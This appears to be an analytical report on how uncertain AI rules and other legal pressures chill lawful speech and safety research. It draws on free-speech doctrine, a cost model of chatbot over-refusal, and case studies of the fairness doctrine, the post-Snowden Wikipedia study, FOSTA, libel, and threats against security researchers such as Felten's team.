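# Chilling effects of uncertain AI rules on useful and safety-relevant speech

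## What a chilling effect is and how an uncertain rule could cause one

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or research because they fear legal or official consequences. During the 2010 American election campaign, for example, the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to put up a billboard in Ohio accusing a congressman, Steve Driehaus, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Ohio law made it a crime to spread false statements about a candidate. Driehaus disputed the accusation, his lawyer threatened legal action, and the company that owned the billboard refused to display the message, although no court had ruled on whether it was false. The group's challenge to the law reached the Supreme Court on a procedural point in 2014, and a federal appeals court struck the law down in 2016.

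The billboard company had little to gain from the message and possibly a lot to lose. Companies that run AI chatbots make a similar choice on an enormous scale. Their systems answer questions about named people, illnesses and elections, and any of those answers might break some law. When a model declines a request, developers call it a refusal. Over-refusal is declining a lawful and harmless request. People who test these systems have a related worry, because red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for failures so that someone can fix them, often involves producing output that a law or a contract forbids. Many testers therefore want a safe harbor, a promise or legal rule that protects people from penalties if they meet stated conditions.

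FIRE, an American free-speech group, warned in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that vague state laws on AI encourage developers to suppress lawful outputs, restrict what their models can do or deny people information. The warning is plausible, but FIRE based it on its experience with older media and reported no measured change in any AI system.

### The legal idea

The word "chill" came into American free-speech law during the Cold War. Oklahoma required state employees to swear that they had not belonged, in the past five years, to any organisation that the US Attorney General deemed subversive. The Supreme Court struck the oath down in Wieman v. Updegraff (1952). In a separate opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that such a demand tends to "chill that free play of the spirit" which teachers ought to cultivate. He was concerned that teachers who had done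 nothing wrong would hesitate to join any organisation. *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (Bedi, 2021) dates the concept to this opinion.

The Supreme Court made this worry the basis of a libel rule in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). The newspaper had run an advertisement that criticised the treatment of civil-rights demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama, and contained small factual errors. A jury awarded the city's police commissioner $500,000. Alabama let defendants escape liability by proving that a statement was true, but the Court thought this protected speech far too little. In the passage that Penney (2022) singles out in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Justice William Brennan reasoned that people may withhold criticism that they believe, and that is in fact true, because they doubt that they can prove it in court or fear the expense of trying. Since Sullivan, a public official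 who sues for libel has had to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

A rule can chill speech without punishing anyone. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court considered a statute that had the post office hold foreign mail it classed as communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. Nobody faced a penalty for asking, but the Court struck the statute down because some people, such as schoolteachers without tenure, might well prefer not to put their names on a request.

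In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), a case about threatening messages, Justice Elena Kagan described three worries that can deter people from speaking. A speaker may be unsure whether a statement is legal, may fear that a court will wrongly find it illegal, or may expect to win but not want to pay for a legal defense. Clearer drafting alone could ease only the first worry.

A speech law is vague if people can't tell what it forbids, and overbroad if it forbids lawful speech along with the unlawful. Bedi's example is an imaginary federal law against saying anything vulgar to a politician. It is vague because nobody knows what counts as vulgar, and overbroad because much rude criticism of politicians is lawful. A law can also be overbroad without being vague, as a ban on all leaflets would be. American courts allow an unusual challenge to overbroad laws, in which a person whose own speech the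 state could validly punish may still challenge the law on behalf of everyone it might silence. If the court agrees, it strikes down the whole law.

The Supreme Court has never settled how much proof of silenced speech a chilling-effect claim needs, as *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, shows. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Court turned away activists who said that army surveillance inhibited them, calling their complaint a "subjective" chill. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, although the state already promised to keep the names secret and the dissent saw no proof that the rule had deterred anyone. *Chill* concludes that the justices invoke the idea when it helps the result they want. Whether or not that is fair, a judicial finding of "chill" is usually a prediction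 and is weak evidence that anybody actually fell silent.

The legal doctrine also covers only part of the subject. Youn (2013) defines the chilling effect as an indirect result of government action, because the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US Constitution, restrains only government. A researcher who drops a project for fear of breaching a company's contract loses just as much speech but has no constitutional claim.

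### Why wrongful silence might be the worse mistake

The standard theory comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, Schauer (1978) began with an ideal legal system, in which everyone knows exactly what the law forbids and courts never err. In that system, a law against harmful speech would deter only harmful speech, and Schauer called this deterrence benign. But real courts make mistakes, and rational speakers have to allow for them, so people keep quiet about things that the Constitution protects. Schauer wanted the law to prevent this kind of chilling.

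A court can wrongly punish speech that the law protects, or it can fail to punish speech that the law prohibits. No rule of evidence or drafting removes both kinds of mistake, and a rule that reduces one usually increases the other, so lawmakers must decide which is worse. Schauer argued that, because the Constitution gives speech exceptional weight, wrongly silencing someone is worse than wrongly allowing a harmful statement. He concluded that courts should design rules that risk the second mistake rather than the first. Criminal trials lean in a comparable way by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

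The Court applied this argument in *Sullivan*. It protected careless falsehoods about police commissioners, though it did not think they had value, so that people with true things to report would not have to be certain before speaking. Kendrick, in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect*, describes such protection as "strategic" because the law protects some bad speech to leave breathing space for good speech.

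Giving speech breathing space can harm the people it is about. *Fear and Free Speech* (Norton, 2025) includes the examples of people who cannot recover damages for harmful falsehoods because they cannot prove recklessness, and of a grieving father whose loss strangers exploited to publicise their own views. Schauer's preference holds only while the speech at risk is worth more than what its targets lose. That assumption is well founded for political criticism but much less so for a machine's invented accusation against a private person.

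Kendrick accepts that some laws chill speech, but she doubts that judges can turn this intuition into a precise rule. To choose recklessness over negligence as the test for liability, a judge would need to know how many more true statements people would make under one than under the other, and nobody knows that. Penney disputes Schauer's assumption that speakers weigh risks and benefits, because research on deterrence finds that people seldom know the law and often don't calculate. Penney thinks social conformity explains chilling effects much better, and predicts the largest effects where a threat is personal, such as a letter addressed to the recipient by name.

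These criticisms apply unevenly to AI. An AI company employs lawyers who know the law and are paid to weigh risks, so Schauer's model fits it better than it fits the ordinary citizen he had in mind. A graduate student who receives a stern letter from a company looks more like Penney's case. Bedi adds that chilling need not mean silence, since a worried speaker may only soften the wording. In his experiment with restaurant reviews, broader rules changed the tone but left the message intact. A chatbot that hedges every sentence about medicine would show the same effect.

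### From a rule to a missing answer

An uncertain rule is a law, contract term or official demand whose scope is hard to predict for the people it may apply to. It suppresses speech through several steps, any of which can fail to happen. Suppose a state forbids companies to train chatbots to provide "emotional support", as some of the bills that FIRE criticises would do. Nobody can tell whether a kind reply to a recently widowed user counts as "support" until a court decides. The rule matters only if someone at the company notices it and thinks it might apply. That person, probably a lawyer, then has to judge how likely a penalty is and advise the company. The widowed user is affected only once a developer acts on that advice, perhaps with a filter that blocks whole topics because that is easier than judging each reply.

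The law may have no effect if the company never hears of it or isn't concerned about it. Even if the company adds a filter, the user may be no worse off if a competitor gives an equally good answer. The company might also have added the filter without the law, because its own clinicians asked for it.

Researchers go through the same steps with fewer people. A university's lawyer, or the researcher alone, reads a contract or a statute, guesses at the legal risk, and drops the test or leaves out part of the paper. The public never learns the result, or that anything is missing.

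A clear law can also stop useful work if it makes no exception for testing. Laws against child sexual abuse images, for example, make it difficult to check whether an image generator can produce them. Strictly, a clear ban chills lawful acts close to the one it forbids, not the forbidden act itself. These include tests that would produce no illegal image but that a nervous institution would rather not defend.

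Private contracts are another source. Terms of service, the contract a user accepts to use a product, may prohibit the probing that red teaming requires, and a company can close a tester's account without going to court. Officials can also apply pressure informally, through a public letter or a phone call. There may then be no rule to challenge, and the company may prefer to say that it changed its product for its own reasons.

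Each source of pressure needs a different remedy. Better drafting helps when a statute is unclear, but not when it is clear and lacks an exception. A company can quickly rewrite its terms of service. Informal pressure is the hardest to address because recipients who comply quietly leave very little evidence.

### Who gains from an answer, and who pays for it

Much of the case for expecting AI companies to be over-careful depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot provider earns 1 cent from an answer, and a lawsuit over an answer costs it $200,000, win or lose. These figures are invented, but a small gain per answer and a large loss per lawsuit are realistic. Answering pays only if the chance of a suit, multiplied by $200,000, is less than a cent, so the provider should refuse once that chance passes 1 in 20 million.

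Now suppose the answer is worth 50 cents to the user. If the user also bore the legal risk, the break-even chance would be 0.50 ÷ 200,000, or 1 in 400,000, which is 50 times the provider's. The provider will refuse every question whose risk lies between the two figures, even though the answer is worth more than the expected cost of the suits.

If each answer to a certain kind of question carried a 1 in 2 million risk of a lawsuit, ten million answers would lead to about five lawsuits and cost the provider $1 million. The answers would earn the provider only $100,000, so it would decline to give them, and users would lose answers worth $5 million to them. The provider could make this choice without misreading the law or being overly cautious.

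The gap also explains why uncertainty might matter so much. No lawyer can tell a risk of 1 in 20 million from a risk of 1 in 2 million, yet the decision to answer depends on the difference. If a new statute raises the lawyer's estimate of the risk even slightly, a whole category of answers can go from barely worth giving to not worth giving.

There are good reasons not to take the 50-fold figure too literally. A chatbot that refuses too often loses subscribers, so an answer is worth more to the provider than the cent it brings in. Many requests carry no legal risk. The calculation also leaves out any harm the answers cause. If the five lawsuits came from people the chatbot had spread falsehoods about, their injuries would have to be weighed against the $5 million of benefit to users, and refusing might be right.

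The billboard owner in Ohio was in business for profit, yet it gave in to a single threat. The Supreme Court does not apply the overbreadth doctrine to advertising, on the theory that the profit motive makes commercial speakers hard to deter. That theory makes sense for advertisers, who collect the profit their speech generates, but a chatbot company collects only a cent from an answer.

Researchers can face an even wider gap between the public benefit of speaking and their own. Someone who reports a dangerous flaw in a widely used model may protect millions of people but gain only one publication, and a lawsuit could take their savings.

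### Uncertainty can also make people careless

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, found that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead people to take too much care (over-compliance) or too little (under-compliance), so a vaguer rule does not necessarily cause more silence. They had set out the algebra a year earlier in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

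Let x be the care that an actor takes, measured by what it costs, and let h(x) be the expected harm that remains. F(x) is the chance that a court will judge x to have been enough. An actor who took enough care pays nothing, and one who did not pays for the whole harm. The actor therefore chooses x to minimise

x + [1 − F(x)] h(x).

In Craswell and Calfee's version, x measures carelessness, and the actor maximises private benefit minus the probability of liability times the harm. Reversing the direction of x gives the version used here.

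For example, let x be the level of care and h(x) = 100e^(−x/10) the resulting harm, which starts at 100 and falls by roughly a tenth with each unit of care. The best level for society minimises x + h(x), which happens at about 23. At that level the remaining harm is 10, and one more unit of care would prevent about one unit of harm. Suppose courts try to require this level, but the level they actually require is normally distributed around it with standard deviation s. What does an actor already at 23 gain from one more unit of care?

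Extra care benefits the actor in two ways. It reduces the bill by 1 in the half of cases where the court still finds against the actor, which is worth 0.5 on average. It also raises the chance of avoiding the bill by about 0.4/s, and avoiding the bill saves 10, so this is worth about 4/s. The total gain is about 4/s + 0.5, against a cost of 1.

| Spread of the legal standard (s) | Gain from one more unit of care at 23 | Care the actor ends up choosing |
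|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 20.2 |

With s = 2, the actor over-complies because a little more care greatly reduces the risk of losing in court. With s = 20, the court's decision is close to random. An extra unit of care raises the chance of a favorable ruling by only two percentage points, so the actor saves its money and under-complies. Excess caution peaks at moderate uncertainty, then falls as uncertainty grows until the actor takes too little care.

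The result depends on how courts set damages. Uncertainty pushes actors towards excess care because an actor that falls slightly short of the standard pays for all the harm. If courts charged only for the harm that acceptable care would have prevented, the 4/s term would vanish, and uncertainty could only make actors take too little care. Fixed penalties and libel awards for the whole injury also jump at the line, so speech law often encourages over-caution in the same way. Craswell and Calfee also show that actors who dislike risk lean further towards excess care.

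Their model assumes that the actor bears the whole cost of its own care. A chatbot provider doesn't, because when it takes care by refusing, the user bears most of the loss. If the provider feels only a fiftieth of that loss, one more unit of care costs it 0.02, while the gain in the worked case never drops below 0.5. The provider will therefore be too careful however wide the spread of the legal standard. If enforcement is rare, a wide spread can make the provider careless again. When only one harm in a hundred leads to a suit, the gain falls to about 0.025 at s = 2, just above the cost, and to 0.007 at s = 20, well below it. Thus a provider facing a vague and rarely enforced law may rationally do very little about it, while a few highly visible lawsuits under the same law could make it refuse far too much.

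Later work hasn't settled the matter. Baker and Raskolnikov concluded that uncertainty hurts firms when regulators are more likely to pursue worse offenders, but may otherwise be harmless or even help them (*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). *Probabilistic Compliance*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that less uncertainty tends to lead firms to take more compliant positions. If so, vague laws may often make firms bolder, when free-speech lawyers would expect them to stay silent.

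### What a claim of chilling has to establish

Theory alone can't show whether a given AI rule reduced or increased speech, so a claim that it chilled speech has to rest on the facts of the case. Those facts include what the rule was and how uncertain its reach was to the people who had to act on it. A clear ban, an unclear statute and a hostile letter may all lead to the same refusal, but only the unclear statute needs redrafting.

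It is hard to identify what speech or research a rule has stopped. When a company announces a withdrawal, there is a date and a product name to cite, but a researcher who never began a test leaves no record unless someone asks. Researchers can use surveys to ask, but the answers show what people believe about their own motives.

AI companies restrict their products for many reasons besides uncertain rules, including bad publicity, cost, unreliable models, and their own views about harm. A refusal that began before the law was passed, or that is equally common in places where the law does not apply, probably has another cause. Ruling out other causes is usually the hardest part of identifying a chilling effect. The best evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which a rule changes for some people or places but not others, and such changes are uncommon.

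Identifying a chilling effect requires asking whether the lost speech was lawful and useful. Schauer's preference for erring on the side of speech assumes that something valuable is at stake. A filter that stops a chatbot from inventing a criminal record for a real person removes a falsehood, and Sullivan protected falsehoods only for the sake of true statements that people might otherwise withhold. If the filter also blocks accurate reporting about that person, only the loss of that reporting counts as a chilling effect.

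## Broadcasting, surveillance and sex-trafficking law: chilling effects measured before AI

A rule change can reveal a chilling effect only if someone was already tracking speech before the change. For American radio, such a record happened to exist, because a trade yearbook had listed stations' formats for years when the government dropped a rule that broadcasters said silenced them.

### The end of the fairness doctrine

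From 1949 the fairness doctrine of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, required stations to cover important controversial issues and give people with opposing views a reasonable chance to reply. A listener who thought a station was one-sided could complain to the FCC. The station then had to pay for a legal response, might have to give away airtime, and in the worst case could lose its licence. A station could meet its duty to cover issues with a few bland programmes, and airing provocative ones invited complaints.

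The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC (1969), but said it would reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce coverage. The case arose after the preacher Billy James Hargis bought 15 minutes on a small Pennsylvania station for $7.50 and spent two of them attacking the journalist Fred Cook. The station refused Cook free time to answer. Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, recount background that the justices seem not to have known. The Democratic National Committee had been monitoring right-wing radio and helped Cook to complain. Its wider effort before the 1964 election sent stations 1,035 letters and won 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, described the strategy as using the doctrine "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters". Most of the stations that carried Hargis dropped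 the programme, since a talk that brought in $7.50 wasn't worth the legal expense of a complaint.

In 1985 the FCC concluded after a formal inquiry that the fairness doctrine had a chilling effect. One case in the file involved a California referendum on bottle recycling. The measure's supporters wired 500 stations and demanded twice as much free airtime from any that ran the beverage industry's advertisements. Two-thirds of the stations refused the advertisements. But the FCC relied mainly on testimony from broadcasters, who stood to benefit from the doctrine's repeal. It abolished the doctrine in August 1987.

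Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, used the doctrine's repeal to test whether it had chilled speech. If the doctrine had deterred stations from covering public issues, such programming should have grown after the repeal, whereas it should have declined if the doctrine had encouraged coverage. News, talk and public-affairs formats made up 4.3% of AM radio formats in 1975, about 6.7% in 1987 and 27.6% in 1995. By contrast, the supply of informational programming hardly changed after 1981, when the FCC stopped expecting AM stations to devote 8% of their programming to something other than entertainment but left the fairness doctrine in place.

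The timing fits a chilling effect, but AM stations had another reason to switch to talk. FM sounds better, so it suits music, and by 1979 it had overtaken AM in listeners. The number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995. An AM station losing its music audience might have tried talk with or without the doctrine. From 1988 it could also fill its afternoons with Rush Limbaugh's nationally syndicated show. Repeal may have helped the show spread, though, since under the doctrine every station carrying it might have had to give someone airtime to reply.

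FM stations make a poor comparison group because the repeal freed them too. Their informational share rose only from 4.6% to 7.4% over the twenty years. Hazlett and Sosa sensibly argue that repeal let AM exploit its advantage in speech, but this means the doctrine alone can't explain the boom. They left FM out of their statistical analysis because FM stations had changed how they reported formats.

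The FCC kept its rules on personal attacks and political editorials, which had given Cook the right to reply, until a court ordered it to abolish them in 2000. So talk radio boomed while people whom a host attacked could still claim airtime. Either stations no longer expected the FCC to enforce those rules, or the rules had deterred them less than the general duty of balance. Format is also only a rough measure of speech, since a "talk" station may broadcast political argument or gardening advice. I think the repeal caused some of the growth, but nobody can say how much.

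### Reading about terrorism after June 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which revealed how widely the agency collected internet communications. People learned that the government might be watching them, but no law changed that month and reading an encyclopedia remained legal.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after the disclosures. They asked independent raters how sensitive the search terms were and used popular searches as a baseline. Searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, applied the same idea to Wikipedia, which publishes view counts for each article. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the study's careful data work and statistical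 checks.

Penney chose 48 articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, that matched the terrorism keywords on a government list for monitoring social media. The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

A comparison of two averages misleads if readership was already changing. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

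Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃P + ε.

Here Y is the total views in month t, D is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and P counts the months since them. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop in June 2013, β₃ is the change in the trend, and ε is the remaining variation. A chilling effect would make β₂ negative, and a growing one would make β₃ negative as well, but so would anything else that reduced readership at about the same time.

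The result depended on whether the analysis included the page on Hamas, which drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. With the page included, total views fell by about a third in June 2013 and the trend did not change significantly. Without it, they fell by about a quarter and then kept declining, which Penney interpreted as a possible lasting chilling effect.

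The study also included comparison groups of articles that readers had no reason to worry about viewing. For the 30 terrorism articles that a survey had rated most sensitive, the estimated June drop was 26%. The share of that drop attributable to surveillance depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

| Comparison group | Its own estimated drop in June 2013 | Extra drop for terrorism articles |
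|---|---|---|
| 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% | 24 points |
| 26 of the most popular articles | about 7% | about 19 points |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 11 points |
| 23 articles on domestic security | 19% | 7 points |

The security articles are the closest in subject to the terrorism articles and show the smallest gap from them. Penney calls their 19% drop statistically insignificant in the text, but the appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, so a change that large would occur by chance alone about once in a hundred times. After a correction for similarity between neighbouring months, the security drop was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the terrorism drop remained at 25%.

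The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's research in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired a statistician to challenge it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that views of the terrorism articles, excluding the one on Hamas, had peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. Penney's model also showed a significant break when he set the break date to April or May. These articles also get fewer views in summer, and 6 of the 15 months after the disclosures were summer months, compared with 3 of the 17 before. One of the "popular" comparison articles was a list of deaths in 2012, whose traffic collapsed when the year ended.

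Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that a break in June fitted the data better than one in March, April or May in 46 of 48 tests. The result held without the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate, which had attracted many readers after the bombing. Penney also showed that views of each of the four most sensitive articles rose before June and fell afterwards. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, replied that the decline had begun in May, too early for events in June to have caused it.

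Both experts claimed more than their evidence supported. Salzberg emphasized that only 2 of the 48 articles peaked in May 2013, but an article can peak in 2012 and still lose nervous readers a year later. Penney's four most sensitive articles were about improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, subjects people would look up after a bombing and lose interest in a few weeks later. Neither expert fitted a model that allowed for both the bombing and the disclosures, which was needed to settle the dispute.

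The weakest claim is that the chill lasted. Salzberg found that average views between 2015 and 2018 were often as high as in the busiest months before the disclosures. Penney objected that the later figures included mobile readers and the earlier ones did not, but when Salzberg adjusted for this, views were still at about their 2012 to 2014 level. I think a short-lived chill in June 2013 is likely, partly because the Google study found one in separate data with its own baseline. It was probably closer to Google's 5% than to Wikipedia's 25%. We can't tell from view counts whether the missing readers went without the information or found it elsewhere.

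### FOSTA and the personal ads

The Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) became US law on 11 April 2018. It made running an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. It also removed part of websites' immunity for what their users post. Site owners worried that prosecutors might interpret "facilitate" broadly.

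The classified ads site Craigslist closed its American personal ads within two days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill. The company said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit closed several forums in the same week. The cause is clearer than in the radio or Wikipedia studies, because Craigslist acted at once and named the law as its reason. The decision also fits the incentive model, since the free personal ads earned the company nothing directly, while a prosecution could have ruined it.

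The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one case under the new offence in almost three years. Prosecutors said the law was new and older statutes had worked well for them. A law that was almost never enforced had closed a large and mostly lawful forum before any court could interpret it. In 2023, a federal appeals court read the law narrowly and rejected a constitutional challenge to it. One of the challengers, Eric Koszyk, was a licensed massage therapist who had lost the Craigslist section that brought in clients.

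The closure of Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, was ordinary enforcement and is not evidence of chilling, although accounts of FOSTA often include it. Federal agents seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law, and prosecutors charged its owners under older laws.

The law and the seizure of Backpage overlapped, which weakens much of the evidence about how people were affected. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf's *Erased* (2020), a study by a collective of sex workers and their allies, surveyed 98 sex workers online and interviewed others who worked on the street. Almost three-quarters of the online group reported more financial insecurity after the law and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used websites to screen clients and exchange warnings. The respondents were volunteers recruited through the collective's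 own networks, there was no comparison group, and the survey could not separate the effect of the law from that of the seizure. I think it is good evidence of the kinds of harm that occurred, but not of how common they were.

FOSTA's supporters also wanted some of this speech to disappear. Advertising prostitution is illegal in nearly all of the United States, so the loss of those ads is not a chilling effect as this report uses the term. The term does cover the loss of lawful speech such as dating ads, massage ads and safety warnings. Some lawful speech was certainly lost, but nobody counted it separately before Craigslist closed the section, so the amount is unknown.

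### Libel and the stories nobody wrote

Claims of chilling effects go back furthest in libel law, but the effects have been measured least there. Eric Barendt and colleagues interviewed British editors, publishers, broadcasters and media lawyers for *Libel and the Media* (1997). They distinguished direct chilling, in which a lawyer cuts or softens a story, from structural chilling, in which nobody commissions the story because everyone knows its subject is likely to cause legal trouble. Regional newspapers and book publishers seemed more cautious than national newspapers, which had lawyers on hand to read copy each night.

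Interviews can detect structural chilling, which leaves no draft to inspect, but editors who dislike libel law have a reason to exaggerate its effects. Some of the losses were real, though. The newspaper owner Robert Maxwell often sued his critics, and the public learned only after his death in 1991 that he had plundered his companies' pension funds.

In 2004, Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon compared more than 1,400 articles from Australian and American newspapers, reasoning that American libel law protects publishers much better. Defamatory allegations were more common in the American papers, particularly about politics and business. Unlike the interviews, this study counted published speech and had a comparison group. But the two countries differ in far more than libel law, and no change in the law allowed a before-and-after comparison. The higher rate of allegations also doesn't show how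 many were true.

### Fear of penalties or pressure to conform

In 2013 Kendrick questioned two predictions that judges make when they extend protection for speech. They assume that the existing law silences people who have lawful things to say, and that the new protection will lead those people to speak again. Kendrick called the evidence "flimsy", and Penney quotes that judgement as a reason for doing the Wikipedia study. Kendrick also thought that proving the absence of a chilling effect was just as hard as proving its existence.

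The later studies make it hard to maintain that chilling never happens, since Craigslist did close its personals, but they give much less support to the second prediction. The fairness doctrine is the only case here in which researchers checked whether speech returned after a rule ended. None of the studies compares negligence with recklessness as a test for liability, so Kendrick's point about that choice still stands.

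Penney instead inferred from the Wikipedia results that fear of prosecution could not fully explain the drop in views and that surveillance creates a broader pressure to conform. The study had asked 415 internet users to rate the terrorism topics from 1 to 5. On average, they gave 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble for reading about a topic, and 2.62 for how likely they were to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The inference is reasonable, though 2.62 is below the middle of the scale, so the average respondent did not expect to avoid the topics. Penney's later work, including a 2025 book also called *Chilling Effects*, developed this into a general theory that people under threat or observation fall back on what they think others expect of them.

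The two accounts predict different behavior from companies and individuals. If penalties cause the silence, a company should act early, as Craigslist did, drop its least profitable speech first, and restore it once a court narrows the law or a legislature repeals it. AM radio after 1987 roughly fits this pattern. If conformity causes the silence, individuals should react to publicity and to a sense of being watched even when their legal risk is close to zero, and legal reassurance might not get them to speak again.

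The division isn't clean, because companies are made up of people. Dan Rather, the CBS news anchor, told the FCC about working as a young reporter at a Houston radio station owned by a newspaper. The newspaper's journalists did not worry about the regulator, but those at the station discussed what it might think of particular reports, so it could affect their work without a lawyer forbidding anything. Companies also watch one another, and a safety filter or a banned topic can become standard practice in an industry after the legal reason for it has gone. Changing the law may then do little to end the practice.

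### Choosing a date, a comparison and a count

People may respond to a rule change before it takes legal effect, so the legal date can be the wrong starting point for a study. Craigslist acted before FOSTA was law. The FCC declared in 1985 that the fairness doctrine no longer served the public interest, so stations may have relaxed two years before the repeal. Researchers should use the date when people came to expect the change, and choose it before seeing the results. Trying several dates until one fits will usually produce an apparent effect, as the dispute over April, May and June 2013 showed.

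A comparison group must follow the same trend as the affected group before the change and be unaffected by the change. National rules make such a group hard to find. Penney's infrastructure articles were losing readers before the disclosures, while the terrorism articles were gaining them, so the gap between the two after June is weaker evidence of a chilling effect than it seems. Comparing a state that passes a law with a neighbour that rejects it works better, unless companies apply the strictest state's rule everywhere.

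Studies of chilling effects should count the speech at issue directly. Station formats, page views and editors' recollections are indirect measures, and each left room for another explanation. For a chatbot, researchers could ask the same model a fixed set of lawful questions before and after a law takes effect, from places where the law applies and places where it doesn't, and record which questions it declines. The developer would also have to leave the model unchanged between tests, or at least disclose when it made changes.

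## Security researchers under anti-hacking and copyright law

Nobody keeps a record of the security flaws that researchers found but never reported, so most of the evidence comes from asking the researchers. Their silence would matter to the public because outsiders find most of the critical flaws in commercial software, according to *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017).

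### How a useful test can break the law

Good-faith security researchers test systems to find and report flaws, taking care to avoid harm. Their tests can involve the same acts a thief might commit, such as probing a login page, unlocking a device's software or opening an account under a false name. Several laws apply to these acts whatever the motive.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Companies can also sue under it. For years, some prosecutors and companies argued that users who broke a website's rules lost their authorization, which would have let companies define a federal crime in their terms of service. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic reported that in 2020 more than 75 security researchers urged the Supreme Court to reject broad readings of the law.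 Van Buren v. United States (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court ruled that he had not violated the CFAA, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts the person is allowed to use. It did not decide whether a contract can put an area off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

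Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 mainly to protect music and films, but software is also copyrighted, so the law can cover locks on the code in a car or an insulin pump. Section 1201 also forbids distributing tools that bypass locks, which worries researchers who want to publish code.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to try to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and a good motive is no defence. A tester who finds an exposed database and opens one record to check may have committed the offence.

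Terms of service often prohibit automated access, false names and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it operates). Breaking these terms is usually a civil matter, but a company can still send a threatening letter without involving a prosecutor.

Some of these rules are clear, such as a contractual ban on reverse engineering. The reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is much harder to predict, and the law abroad can be harder still. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) reports on interviews with researchers in the EU. Some did not know what legal risks their work carried, and one described research that technically broke another country's law.

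The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, points out in its *Coders' Rights Project* that researchers who accidentally break the law while finding a flaw may expose themselves to legal action by reporting it. If they keep quiet, the flaw may go unfixed.

### The paper that Felten's team withdrew

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, challenged the public to remove the inaudible watermarks it planned to use against music piracy. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, entered with a team that concluded it had defeated several of the watermarks. According to a workshop official's declaration published by EFF (2001), reviewers for the Information Hiding Workshop ranked the team's paper on the results highly, and the organisers accepted it in February 2001.

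Participants in the challenge had accepted a click-through agreement that waived some legal claims while the challenge ran. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and secretary of the SDMI Foundation, wrote to Felten that the waiver would not cover publishing the results. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) warned that the team could face action under the DMCA and asked Felten to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He acknowledged that Felten's motives appeared to be scientific. Oppenheim sent copies of the letter to the workshop's programme chair, the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked, and Princeton's general counsel.

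After two weeks of negotiations, the programme chair pulled the paper, but a higher committee reinstated it the next day. The authors withdrew it anyway. On 26 April Felten (2001) told the workshop that litigation was "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain, regardless of the merits". He and his colleagues were unwilling to pay for a lawsuit they might well have won, but he did not concede that the record industry was right.

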